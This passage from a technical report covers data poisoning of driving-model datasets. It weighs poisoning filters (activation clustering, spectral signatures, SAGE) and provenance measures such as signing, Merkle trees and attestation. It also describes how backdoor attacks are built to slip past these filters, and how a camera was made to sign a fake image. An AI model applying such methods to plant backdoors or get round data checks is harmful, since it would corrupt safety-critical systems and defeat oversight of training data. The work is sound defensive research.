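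Even with the filters in place, 3 per cent poison raised the error of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 per cent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent. But the attack hardly affected a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. The distance filter limited the damage most, while the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters added almost no protection.

These tests used linear models, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Somebody staging scenes on a street knows none of this, but their clips still cluster together without any planning, because twenty recordings of the same dummy cyclist look alike. A nearest-neighbour filter would probably pass them and flag the only genuine recording of a deer in fog.

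### Neighbours with different labels

Deep k-NN, a defence against clean-label poisoning, needs a labelled training set and a network that turns each image into features. For each image, it finds the k nearest neighbours, which are the images with the most similar features, and removes the image if their most common label differs from its own. The method suits feature-collision attacks, in which, for example, a correctly labelled speed-limit picture has the features of a stop sign. Most of that picture's neighbours will be stop signs, so the filter removes it.

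In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Averaged over repeated runs, it detected between 19 and 219 of them, depending on the attack, and removed about 187 clean images each time. It did worst against gradient matching, detecting at most 56. The poisoned images in that attack only need to push the parameters in the direction the attacker wants, so they can stay among clean images with the same label.

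The usual choice of k is the number of images per class, which is 5,000 in CIFAR-10. That rule would be dangerous in an unbalanced fleet collection. If k is 5,000 and there are only 2,000 deer clips, at least 3,001 of each deer clip's nearest neighbours show something else. If most of those are labelled "no animal", the filter removes every deer clip.

### Clusters in the network's activations

Activation clustering looks for two kinds of sample under one label. A poisoned network may label both a stop sign with a sticker and an ordinary speed-limit sign as "speed limit", but it uses different features to do so. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They train a network on the unchecked data, record the output of its last hidden layer for every sample, and reduce each output to ten numbers.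 They then use the k-means algorithm to sort the samples of each label into two clusters.

The clustering algorithm produces two clusters even if all the data are clean, so the engineer has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The quickest test is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split roughly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst, while poisoned samples formed a small cluster of their own. Chen and colleagues had more success with a slower test, in which they trained a new network without the suspicious cluster and used it to classify the removed samples. If the network classifies most of them as stop signs although they are labeled "speed limit", the cluster is probably poisoned, and the engineer also learns the right label.

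One of the researchers' datasets, LISA, consists of traffic signs cut out of video from a moving car. They added stop signs with a small note stuck to them and labelled these as speed limits. Clustering separated the poisoned images from the honest ones without error, both at 15 per cent of the class and at 33 per cent. It also worked on a mixed class of warning signs, which shows that the method still works when a class has some natural variety. The researchers have no results for shares of 10 per cent or less, because they could not plant a backdoor in the sign classifier with so few poisoned images.

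When very few clips are poisoned, k-means may well divide the clips into day and night rather than poisoned and clean. A faint trigger also makes clustering less reliable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the features of poisoned and clean images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

### Spectral signatures

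The method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also starts by training a network on the unchecked data, but it ranks the samples of each label instead of sorting them into two groups. The score is

s_i = ( (φ(x_i) − φ̄) · v )²

where φ(x_i) stands for the features of sample i in a late layer, φ̄ is their average over all samples with that label, and v is the direction, of length 1, in which these features vary most. The score measures how far a sample lies from the average in that direction. A backdoor trigger tends to produce a strong signal in the network, because it has to outweigh everything else in the picture. The poisoned samples therefore all move the same way, and v points roughly from the honest samples to the poisoned ones.

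The engineer estimates the maximum number of poisoned samples, removes 1.5 times that many from each class, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to one class of CIFAR-10. In most tests, the filter left ten or fewer of these images, but in the worst case it left 57 of 250. The retrained network usually gave the attacker's answer at most one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data.

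The filter produces many false alarms because it does not know which class is poisoned and has to remove samples from all of them. With 500 poisoned images, it removes 750 from each of ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At least 7,000 of these are honest images, which is 14 per cent of the training set. Accuracy hardly changed, since CIFAR-10 has thousands of similar images in every class. Losing honest samples would do more harm to a carmaker that has only a few hundred recordings of an event.

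Tran and colleagues also prove when the ranking works. It separates the two groups if

Δ² ≥ 6σ² / p

where Δ is the distance between their average features, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group, and p is the poisoned share of the class. At 5 per cent, Δ has to be at least 11 times σ. At 0.01 per cent, it has to be 245 times σ. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and the researchers made no effort to find the smallest possible constant. Still, the rarer the poison, the more it has to differ from honest data before this method can be trusted to find it.

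### Attacks that avoid a separate cluster

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both rely on poisoned samples having unusual features, and an attacker who knows this can make those features less unusual. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on 800 images of one class, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which class to check and let the filter remove 135 images. The filter found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in the best case.

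*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed to make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones, which only requires control over some of the training data. Suppose an attacker wants a yellow sticker to make the network classify any sign as a speed limit. They add stickers to images of many kinds of sign and label most of them as speed limits, but keep the correct label on the rest. Because the sticker alone no longer reliably predicts the label, the network has to combine it with other features of the sign. This moves the poisoned images closer to the clean ones in the network's internal representation.

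The correctly labelled sticker images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker puts faint or partial stickers in the training images, varying which part appears, and uses the complete sticker for the attack itself. Qi and colleagues report that this got past the existing filters that look for separate clusters and still gave a high attack success rate. An annotator with access to the images could do the same. Someone placing stickers on the street would need faded or torn ones and a way to get the images falsely labelled.

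How well filtering works against later clean-label backdoors depends greatly on the attack. In tests by Han, Atefi and colleagues, activation clustering cut the attack success rate of one backdoor, Narcissus, from 91 to 4 per cent. It had practically no effect on three versions of another, Wicked Oddities, which carefully selects the images to poison. Their success rates were 89 to 94 per cent afterwards. Another filter, FLARE, reduced those three rates to between 7 and 10 per cent, but the resulting networks classified only 46 to 55 per cent of ordinary images correctly, down from about 95.

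Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that better statistics cannot solve this problem in general. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained network tended to label other things as cats if they had a hat. The same kind of dataset could have arisen without tampering, because some people photograph cats in hats. ImageNet also contains a similar effect that nobody planted, in which adding a tennis ball to a picture makes networks more likely to label it "tennis ball", whatever else it shows.

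A filter that looks only at the data has no way to know whether somebody intended a pattern, so it has to assume something about how backdoors differ from honest features. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with it changes the network's output on other examples that have it:

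s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the average output on such examples after training with k of them. To illustrate this on CIFAR-10 they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data, although their actual detector uses a cheaper approximation. The assumption is reasonable in one respect: if some other feature is stronger, it would itself make a better backdoor. But the same paper gives pictures of a rare dog breed as an example of a strong honest feature, because one more of them quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A deer on a wet road at night is probably a strong feature for the same reason.

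### Cleaning from verified examples

SAGE, the method that Han, Atefi and colleagues propose, adds information that the training set alone does not contain. A person first confirms that a few samples are poisoned and a few are clean. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, these were two poisoned images and two clean ones from each of the ten classes. A separate network, trained on other photographs so that similar images get similar features, then compares every remaining image with these 22. The estimated probability that an image is poisoned is

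ĝ = Σ exp( τ · cos(z, z_j) ) · g_j / Σ exp( τ · cos(z, z_j) )

Here z is the features of the image, z_j is the features of verified example j, and g_j is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The cosine measures similarity, and τ determines how much more weight the closest examples get. The filter removes the image if ĝ is at least 0.5.

The filter compares each image with 20 clean examples and 2 poisoned ones, so it removes an image only if it resembles the poisoned ones considerably more. If the image is equally similar to all the clean examples and equally similar to both poisoned ones, its similarity to the poisoned ones must be higher by more than ln(10)/τ. The paper gives τ as 13.0 in one place and 3.5 in another for what seems to be the same network. The required difference would be 0.18 or 0.66, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it is unclear how strict the filter is.

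The table compares the methods on feature collision, gradient matching and a third clean-label attack, all on CIFAR-10. The ranges cover the averages for the three attacks at three strengths.

| Method | Poisoned images found, of 500 | Honest images removed, of 49,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 19 to 219 | about 187 |
| Meta-Sift | 24 to 105 | 895 to 976 |
| EPIC | 57 to 481 | 8,736 to 20,115 |
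| SAGE | 480 to 500 | 272 to 506 |

EPIC removes images whose effect on training is isolated from that of the others. Meta-Sift is designed to pick out a small clean subset, but the researchers used it in reverse to discard the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, so the comparison is a little unfair to Meta-Sift.

The paper's attack success rates are harder to interpret than the counts in the table, because the researchers may have trained the defended and undefended networks differently. In one gradient-matching test, Deep k-NN removed about 205 of 50,000 images, only 19 of them poisoned. The attack success rate fell from 75 to 10 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 94.9 to 89.7 per cent. Removing 0.4 per cent of the images should not lower accuracy by five points. If the training did differ, the filters account for only part of the fall in attack success rates.

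SAGE did worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, finding only 126 of 250 poisoned images. It also left the attack success rate of one Wicked Oddities backdoor at 46 per cent. When the researchers drew the clean examples at random, without covering every class, the filter removed 1,500 to 2,200 unpoisoned images.

Attackers could try to defeat SAGE by making their poisoned samples differ from one another, so that two confirmed ones provide little information about the rest. Han, Atefi and colleagues call this the most basic threat to their method, but they have not tested it. They also have not tested what happens if a poisoned image is mistakenly included among the verified clean ones.

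Finding the first two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part for a carmaker. If 100 of 1,000,100 clips are poisoned, an inspector choosing clips at random would have to view about 20,000 on average to come across two, and would have to recognise both. In an earlier study that the SAGE paper cites, 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of poisons that left the labels intact. At that rate, the inspector would have to view about 140,000 clips. It would be far quicker to start from an incident, a confession or a strange junction that an engineer notices. SAGE could then look for similar clips, although the poisons it found in the experiments were pixel changes, which differ from a physical dummy on a street.

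### Comparing sensors, motion and labels

A filter can check more data in a recording from a car than in a single photograph. BMW's clips, for example, combine video with other sensor readings, driving data and a GPS position. Attackers who falsify one of these have to change the others to match.

Suppose the camera image puts an obstacle 25 metres ahead, with a typical error of 2 metres, and the radar puts it at 31 metres, with a typical error of 0.5. An engineer can divide the difference by the error expected for it:

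r = (d_camera − d_radar) / √(σ_camera² + σ_radar²)

The result is −2.9. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap at least this large in either direction occurs in about 0.4 per cent of genuine measurements, so the clip is suspicious but far from proven false. Cars with LiDAR allow a similar comparison, although the frustum attack can evade it.

The car's motion also has to obey physics. At low sideways forces, a car with wheelbase L that travels at speed v with its front wheels turned by an angle δ changes direction at a rate of

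ω = v · tan(δ) / L

A car with a wheelbase of 3 metres, travelling at 10 metres a second with its front wheels turned by 5 degrees, should turn at about 17 degrees a second. If the video shows it driving straight ahead, either the video or the steering data is wrong. A recorded stop from 50 km/h in one second would need a deceleration of 13.9 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage. Someone with an altered car could avoid such errors by driving the route and replacing only a small part of each frame.

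Engineers can also check labels against other measurements in the clip. In the lane-detection attack with two traffic cones, the attacker redrew the lane boundary to lead into the next lane. If those images had come from a fleet, the steering data would show that the car had stayed in its lane, and software could flag the label. The check would fail if the attacker steered left at each pair of cones. It would also miss a false object label, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" may not conflict with any other measurement.

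### Comparing cars with each other and with maps

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) tests a defence that compares data from different cars. In collaborative perception, cars exchange sensor data while driving so that each can see what the others see. The researchers assumed that one car sends false data, such as data showing a vehicle that does not exist, and their attacks succeeded in over 86 per cent of simulated cases. As a defence, the cars also exchange maps that mark each patch of ground as free, occupied or unknown. If one car marks a patch as free and another marks it as occupied, at least one of them is wrong. Checking for these conflicts detected 91.5 per cent of the attacks in simulation, with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent.

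The study concerns live sharing, where false data can make another car brake within seconds, and it did not test whether the data would poison a network trained later. A carmaker checking an archive has more time than a moving car, but it rarely has two views of the same moment. On the street from the earlier example, ten participating cars pass in a day, so the chance that one passes within any given ten minutes is about 7 per cent. That car will upload a recording only if something sets off its collection trigger. A recording of a driver passing a harmless blue bin without braking would be ideal evidence against someone who brakes at every bin, but the manufacturer never receives it because nothing set off the trigger.

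Cinà and colleagues suggest collecting data at randomly chosen times and places, which makes it harder for an attacker to control what enters the training set. A carmaker that receives a suspicious clip from a junction could also have the next few cars record the same junction. This works best for fixed objects, such as signs and buildings. If the clip shows a cyclist who is gone an hour later, that is not evidence against the clip, because a real cyclist could also have left by then.

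Comparing clips with a map can expose some poisoned samples. A clip that shows an 80 km/h sign where the map lists 30 should be reviewed, as should a GPS track that passes through a building. But maps do not record cyclists, deer or traffic cones, so they cannot be used to check whether these were really there. Maps also go out of date, so they can conflict with genuine recordings of roadworks and new signs, which carmakers particularly want. If the manufacturer updates the map from the same fleet, false contributors can change the map first and then send clips that match it.

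### Staged scenes and false majorities

All of these checks test whether a recording matches what happened, so they miss staged scenes that were recorded accurately. The radar detects the dummy cyclist at the distance where the camera shows it. The speed falls as the brake pedal goes down, because the driver really braked, and a second car driving past would record the same dummy. Accurate sensors would even make the clip look more trustworthy. The checks would also miss the billboards beside traffic lights, which did show a dog whenever the light was green. An engineer is more likely to catch the staging by noticing that the same dummy, with the same bicycle and jacket, keeps appearing in different clips.

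Comparing contributors with one another is also less reliable when most of them are false. Services that rely on crowd-sensed data can use truth discovery, which estimates the correct value and each contributor's reliability together. It starts from a simple average, gives more weight to the contributors closest to that average, and repeats the calculation with the new weights. This works well when only a few devices are faulty.

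In the Waze example, three fake cars were at 10 miles an hour and two real ones at 65. If each car's weight is one divided by the square of its distance from the current estimate, the estimate moves from the average of 32 to 22.6, 13.0 and then 10.1. The three fake cars are treated as reliable, and the real ones barely affect the result. With three real cars and two fake ones, the same calculation would have favoured the real ones.

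In *Ghost Riders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether the contributors exist. Two devices that meet on the road would exchange an authenticated record of the meeting, and over time these records would link most real devices into one large network. Fake phones on a server can record meetings with one another but cannot easily meet real devices, so they have few links to the rest of the network. The researchers tested this in simulations. The method would probably not have stopped Weckert's handcart, since his 99 phones were real and he pulled them through real traffic.

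### A hundred poisoned clips in a million

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of poisoned clips and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. The carmaker from the earlier example runs it on 1,000,000 honest clips and 100 poisoned ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of 10,095 alarms are real, or 0.94 per cent. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

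p · d / ( p · d + (1 − p) · f )

where p is the poisoned share of the collection, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If the carmaker wants half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.0095 per cent, or one honest clip in 10,500.

The assumed detector is about as good as SAGE was on CIFAR-10, where SAGE found 96 to 100 per cent of the poisoned images and removed 0.6 to 1 per cent of the honest ones. About half or more of the images SAGE removed were poisoned, because the researchers had poisoned 1 per cent of the dataset. The check between cars in collaborative perception has a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, which would produce 30,000 false alarms in a million clips if the rate carried over.

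A person could review the 10,095 flagged clips, but at two minutes each this would take 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A carmaker could afford that, but the reviewer would see about a hundred clean clips for every poisoned one and might have no visible sign to tell them apart. A second detector with the same rates would cut the false alarms to 100 and still catch 90 of the poisoned clips if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably would not be, because both detectors would flag the same unusual clips. If the second flagged half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 would remain.

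Deleting every clip the detector flags removes only 1 per cent of the honest clips, but the false alarms will not be spread evenly. Suppose the detector flags half of the 2,000 honest clips of deer on wet roads, because few other clips resemble them, and 0.9 per cent of all other honest clips. The overall false-alarm rate is still 1 per cent, but deleting the flagged clips removes 1,000 of the 2,000 honest deer clips along with 95 of the 100 staged ones.

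The steering error from false labels without a cue then falls from 0.48 to about 0.05 degrees, but the carmaker loses half of the recordings it built the collection to gather. If the staged clips contained a cue, the five that remain might still be enough for a backdoor. Nobody has measured how many clips are needed for one in driving data. People could review all 2,100 deer clips in 70 hours, at two minutes each. For rare situations, a carmaker may therefore do better if it uses the detector to choose which clips a person watches first, and deletes only those where the person can explain what is wrong.

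## Proving where a recording came from

Filtering clips by their content misses some poisoned clips and rejects some clean ones. Provenance is a verifiable record of which device produced a piece of data and what people or software did to it afterwards. If a carmaker can trace each clip to one of its own cars and show that nobody has changed it since, an attacker can no longer use a laptop to pose as cars that don't exist, or swap files in the archive undetected. This requires cryptography in the car, in the archive and at the start of each training run.

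### Signing a clip in the car

Carmakers have published little about how their cars sign clips, if they do, so the following steps describe a generic design. At the factory, a security chip in the car generates a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key. The manufacturer puts the public key into a certificate, a short file that identifies the key as belonging to a genuine car, and signs the certificate with its own key.

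Suppose the car then saves a clip of a cyclist who came out from behind a parked van. Software runs the video, time, GPS position, steering data and other readings through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a digest. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the digest is 256 bits long. Changing one pixel gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. The chip signs the digest with the private key, and the car uploads the clip, the signature and the certificate.

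RSA, an older signature scheme, shows the arithmetic. Its public key is a pair of numbers, for example n = 33 and e = 3, and the matching private key is d = 7. To sign a digest h, the chip calculates

s = h^d mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. If h is 4, then 4⁷ is 16,384 and the signature is 16. The server calculates s^e mod n. Since 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, it gets the digest back. If somebody changed the clip on the way and its digest is now 5, the numbers don't match. A forger would need the 7, which is easy to work out from the factors of 33. Real keys use a number with 617 digits or more, which nobody can factor with today's computers, and real schemes also pad the digest before signing it.

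When a clip arrives, the server checks that the manufacturer signed the certificate and has not revoked it, recomputes the digest, and verifies the signature. It also has to reject clips it has received before, because a copy of a signed clip also has a valid signature.

### Checking the software as well

The chip signs whatever digest it receives. If an attacker has replaced the recording software, the chip will sign a forged clip too. Manufacturers can guard against this with attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from a device that it is genuine and runs approved software. While the car's computer starts up, each program hashes the next one before running it and updates a value m in the chip:

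m ← H( m ‖ H(program) )

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Software can update m this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every program and their order. The server sends the car a fresh random number, the chip signs that number together with m, and the server compares m with the values for approved software. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer.

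Researchers proposed trusted sensors for phones long before carmakers collected video from customers. *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, a 2010 workshop paper by Saroiu and Wolman, describes two designs that address how easily users can fabricate sensor readings. Both need a trusted platform module, a standard security chip. In the first, ordinary apps run inside a virtual machine, and a trusted layer of software outside it reads the sensors and signs the results. This design needs no other hardware but is less secure than the second, which builds the signing into the sensor. In a car, the second design would require a key in every camera, and somebody who controlled the driver-assistance computer could no longer replace frames unnoticed. Compressing the video would also break the signature, unless some other trusted component signed the compressed version.

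In YouProve, a 2011 system for Android phones, trusted software dealt with such edits by comparing the edited photo or sound with the original and signing a report on the differences. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues wrote in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* that finding the right system support for apps that rely on trusted sensors was an open problem.

Some of these ideas have since appeared in consumer products. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed information about origin and edits to media files. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain how Google's Pixel 10 phones use it. The phone generates its signing keys inside a separate security chip. Before Google issues a certificate, its server uses attestation to check that the phone is genuine, that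 it booted an approved version of Android, and that the request came from a registered camera app. The server also checks how recently the phone was patched. The phone has a clock that its owner cannot set, so it can time-stamp a photo without a network connection.

A carmaker could copy most of this, and the clock would suit a car that records a near miss without reception. But the Pixel camera signs single JPEG photos, while a BMW clip combines video with radar and driving data. If the signature covered only the video, an attacker could attach false steering data to it. Google also uses each key for only one photo, so nobody can link two photos by their keys. A carmaker that wants to know which clips came from the same car would have to give up this protection or find another way to link them.

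### From single clips to dataset versions

Between the upload and the training run, engineers blur faces, cut clips and add labels. Each change produces a new file that the car's signature doesn't match. They can keep the connection in a log whose entries form a hash chain:

e_t = H( e_(t−1) ‖ old digest ‖ new digest ‖ operation ‖ person )

Each entry includes the digest of the previous one, so rewriting an early entry changes all the later ones. Anyone who has kept a copy of the latest digest will notice.

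A Merkle tree protects a whole dataset with one digest. Software hashes every clip, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. To prove that a clip belongs to a collection of a million, an engineer needs 20 other digests, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. After replacing a clip, the software recalculates only the digests from that clip's digest up to the root.

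The tree protects only what goes into it, so it has to include the labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme calculates the digest for each sound recording as

leaf = SHA-256( identifier ‖ label ‖ digest of recording ‖ digest of features )

where the features are the processed form of the sound that the network receives. Flipping one label changes the root. Before training, the program compares the root with a signed copy and stops if they differ. That would catch an intruder who changed 48 truck labels after somebody signed the root. A dishonest annotator would change them before, and the signed tree would then preserve the false labels. Dahme concludes that only cryptographic checks of this kind are reliable against such attacks. That goes too far, since the same preprint lists a check of the results for each class as a way to catch label flipping.

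*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) presents a fuller design called VAMP, which extends an earlier Microsoft system for authenticating news photos and videos. The creator of a dataset signs a manifest, a small file containing an identifier, a description of the format, and digests of the data and labels. Certificates follow X.509, the standard that websites use. The model's developer checks the manifest before training and later signs another one for the finished network. The training software also gets manifests, because an intruder could alter it instead of the data.

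A small dataset needs only one digest. For larger datasets, VAMP can calculate a digest for each fixed-length chunk or for each training batch. The training program can then check every batch as it loads. But developers often try several batch sizes, and each size needs its own set of digests. A carmaker that samples clips of deer on wet roads 50 times as often as other clips would probably do better with one digest per clip, as in Dahme's tree.

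VAMP records history by having each manifest point to the manifests of its sources. A braking network's manifest might point to those of its training data and of the older network that engineers fine-tuned, which would point to their own sources. If the braking network is faulty, engineers can follow the pointers back to every dataset behind it. The creators can also enter the manifests in a distributed ledger, a shared record that preserves the order of publication. A signature alone cannot establish that order, because the signer may have deliberately set the clock wrong.

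In this design, a recording's history begins with the dataset's publisher. Unless a carmaker also included signatures from the cars, a forged clip would end up in a dataset bearing the carmaker's valid signature. Stokes and colleagues assume that the VAMP service, the operating systems and the certificate authorities are secure. They built the system as a web service but give no new measurements of its speed.

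Signatures also have to remain trustworthy for as long as the archive exists. Dahme warns that an attacker could store signed records now and forge new ones once a quantum computer can calculate today's private keys. The preprint therefore uses ML-DSA-65, a US standard that should withstand such computers. Its signatures are 3,309 bytes, compared with the usual 64 for elliptic-curve signatures, but the difference is negligible for a clip of several hundred megabytes. Publishing the root at the time of signing also helps, because a forger would then have to replace other people's copies of it.

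### What the checks cost

Checking the data before every training run means reading and hashing all of it again. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a language model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 250 megabytes a second. At this rate, one processor would need 14 to 28 days to hash a million clips of 300 to 600 megabytes each, and a hundred processors would need three to seven hours. A delay of several hours is tolerable before a large training run but inconvenient for small runs started every day.

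Sentry hashes data on the same graphics processors that train the network. For datasets, this was up to 180 times as fast as the version that runs on an ordinary processor. How much the hashing lengthens a training run also depends on how quickly the network works through its data. Checking the data in the graphics processor's memory also prevents an intruder from changing a file between the check and its use.

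Besides Merkle trees, Sentry supports lattice hashing, which adds up the digests of all the samples. In a simplified version, the software keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 100. Three clips with digests 71, 45 and 90 add up to 206, so it stores 6. To delete the second clip, it subtracts 45 to get −39, then adds 100 to get 61. Adding 71 and 90 directly gives the same result. Real digests are long lists of numbers, because with numbers this small an attacker could easily find other clips with the same sum. Updating the sum this way suits a fleet collection, which gains and loses clips every day. However, a wrong sum does not reveal which clip somebody changed.

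*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends the record from files to the steps that produce them. Each step runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can attest to the program it runs. A carmaker could use this to check that an outside company processed its clips with the agreed software and in the agreed order. This check would not catch a wrong label that a person enters into the approved labelling program. *Atlas* also does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

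Spoczynski and colleagues argue that such environments are fast enough, citing experiments in which using them slowed work with language models such as Llama 2 by less than 10 per cent. Their own two test cases also involved fine-tuning text models. Video would put far more data through the isolated part of the processor, so the figure may not apply to it.

Even a complete record of a dataset cannot prove that a developer trained on it. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), provenance can establish which datasets were eligible, and a cryptographic proof can show which batches the developer used. The proofs require a lot of computation, and according to *Training Witnesses* (2026) some methods work only for tiny networks. The method in that paper checks a random sample of the training computation instead, and it can also show that a developer did not use certain data. A carmaker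 that trains its own network has little need for these methods, but one that buys a finished network from a supplier cannot otherwise tell whether the supplier used the clips listed in the manifest.

### Four cases

The table compares four ways of getting false data into training, for a fleet that signs its clips and attests to its software.

| Case | File matches the digest | Signature is valid | Attestation succeeds |
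|---|---|---|---|
| Forged upload without a car's key | Yes | No | No |
| File changed in storage | No | Only for the original file | Not relevant after the upload |
| Key extracted from a car | Yes | Yes, until revocation | Only if the attacker can also fake it |
| Genuine camera facing a staged scene | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker could simulate a thousand BMWs on a server, as researchers did with phones on Waze. If the simulated cars have no certified keys, the carmaker's server rejects every upload. An attacker who has the key from one real car can send any number of clips, but they all count as coming from that car. A Sybil attack therefore requires a separate key for every false contributor.

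An intruder who changes a clip or label in the archive also has to replace the signed digest. That is impossible without a signing key, so the carmaker should keep those keys on a different system from the files. An intruder could still delete every clip of drivers passing the blue bins without braking, and the signatures on the remaining clips would be valid. The root of a Merkle tree reveals the deletion because it depends on the complete set of clips.

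Employees with permission to change data are harder to stop. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models. If such an employee is allowed to sign revisions, a poisoned version will pass every check. The log at least records who signed it, which may deter some people and helps any later investigation.

The third case is realistic because the Berlin researchers extracted keys from Tesla computers. If such a car uploads five forged clips a month and the manufacturer takes eight months to notice, 40 forged clips arrive with valid signatures. Revoking the certificate stops further forgeries but doesn't show which earlier clips are genuine, because the manufacturer rarely knows when the attacker obtained the key. Attestation helps only if the attestation key is still safe in another chip and the attacker cannot make altered software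 look approved.

Sometimes an attacker can get a fake image signed without extracting anything from the camera. Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6 III camera with a software update in August 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He encoded the picture in Nikon's raw format, prepared the file with a second Z6 III that had no signing function, and used the first camera's multiple-exposure mode to turn it into a signed photo. The exploit used a flaw in Nikon's official software, so attestation would still have reported the camera as approved.

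Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, which also invalidated the credentials on honest customers' photos. But the available validation tools did not check for revocation by default, so they kept accepting the pug picture. It failed validation when someone turned the check on. According to PetaPixel, cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing new pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud. A carmaker runs its own server, so it can check for revocation at every upload. But if it found a similar flaw in every car of one model, it would have to choose between rejecting all their clips and accepting some forged ones until an update was ready.

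In the fourth case, every check succeeds because a genuine car did record the dummy cyclist. A film over the lens also goes undetected, since it changes the light before the sensor measures it. Signing inside the camera would not help against either attack. The signature still gives the manufacturer reliable evidence that twenty unusual clips came from one car, if the manufacturer keeps a link between the clips.

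### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires developers to protect high-risk AI systems against outsiders who try to alter how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data. The article leaves the choice of measures to the developer and does not mention signatures.

It also does not apply directly to driving software in type-approved cars, because Article 2(2) exempts AI in products covered by the vehicle approval laws from most of the act. The Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further rules under those laws. Until then, a carmaker's duties come mainly from vehicle regulation.

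UN Regulation 155, which the EU applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, including those from suppliers, and monitor attacks after the sale. Its annex of threats includes attacks on the manufacturer's servers and Sybil attacks, in which false vehicles send messages to a car, but not poisoned training data. An approval authority could still ask about the archive under the general risk assessment, but the regulation doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

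ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers more directly how engineers should specify, verify and maintain datasets. But it is voluntary and mainly concerns unintended errors. Protection against attackers falls largely under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

The most detailed advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the NSA and CISA in the United States with security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations sign the original data with quantum-resistant signatures and that whoever changes the data sign the new version. If engineers permanently store a resized, cropped or flipped image, they should add it as a new entry in an append-only database. Before each training run, they should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole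 database. The guidance is not binding and is mainly for government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure, but a carmaker could follow the same steps.

The NSA's advice on recognising poison is weaker. The agency suggests that abrupt changes in a model's performance indicate an attack and slow ones indicate ordinary changes in the data, but a backdoor can leave measured performance almost unchanged. It also recommends adding honest data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples, but this did little against language-model backdoors that needed only 250 poisoned documents. Finally, it advises organisations to use only authoritative sources as far as possible, which a carmaker can hardly do with fleet data because its sources are customers it knows little about.

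## Using the source of data to limit and undo poisoning

A carmaker cannot choose its contributors as it chooses suppliers, but it can track what each one sends. If its servers record which clips came from the same car, engineers can judge those clips together, limit their combined influence and delete them all after an attack. This requires verifying each car's identity, which signatures can do, and keeping its clips linked after the vehicle identification number is deleted.

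### Testing each source as a unit

Engineers could test suspicious data by training a network with and without it and comparing the results. One clip among a million hardly changes the results, but all the clips from one car may have a measurable effect. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) therefore groups training data by source, such as a device, a user account or a firmware version, and tests each group as a whole.

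If engineers have some examples that they trust, because they checked or collected them themselves, they train two models for each source v. One learns from all the unchecked data D, and the other from the same data without the source's part, D_v. They drop the source if

A(D \ D_v) > A(D)

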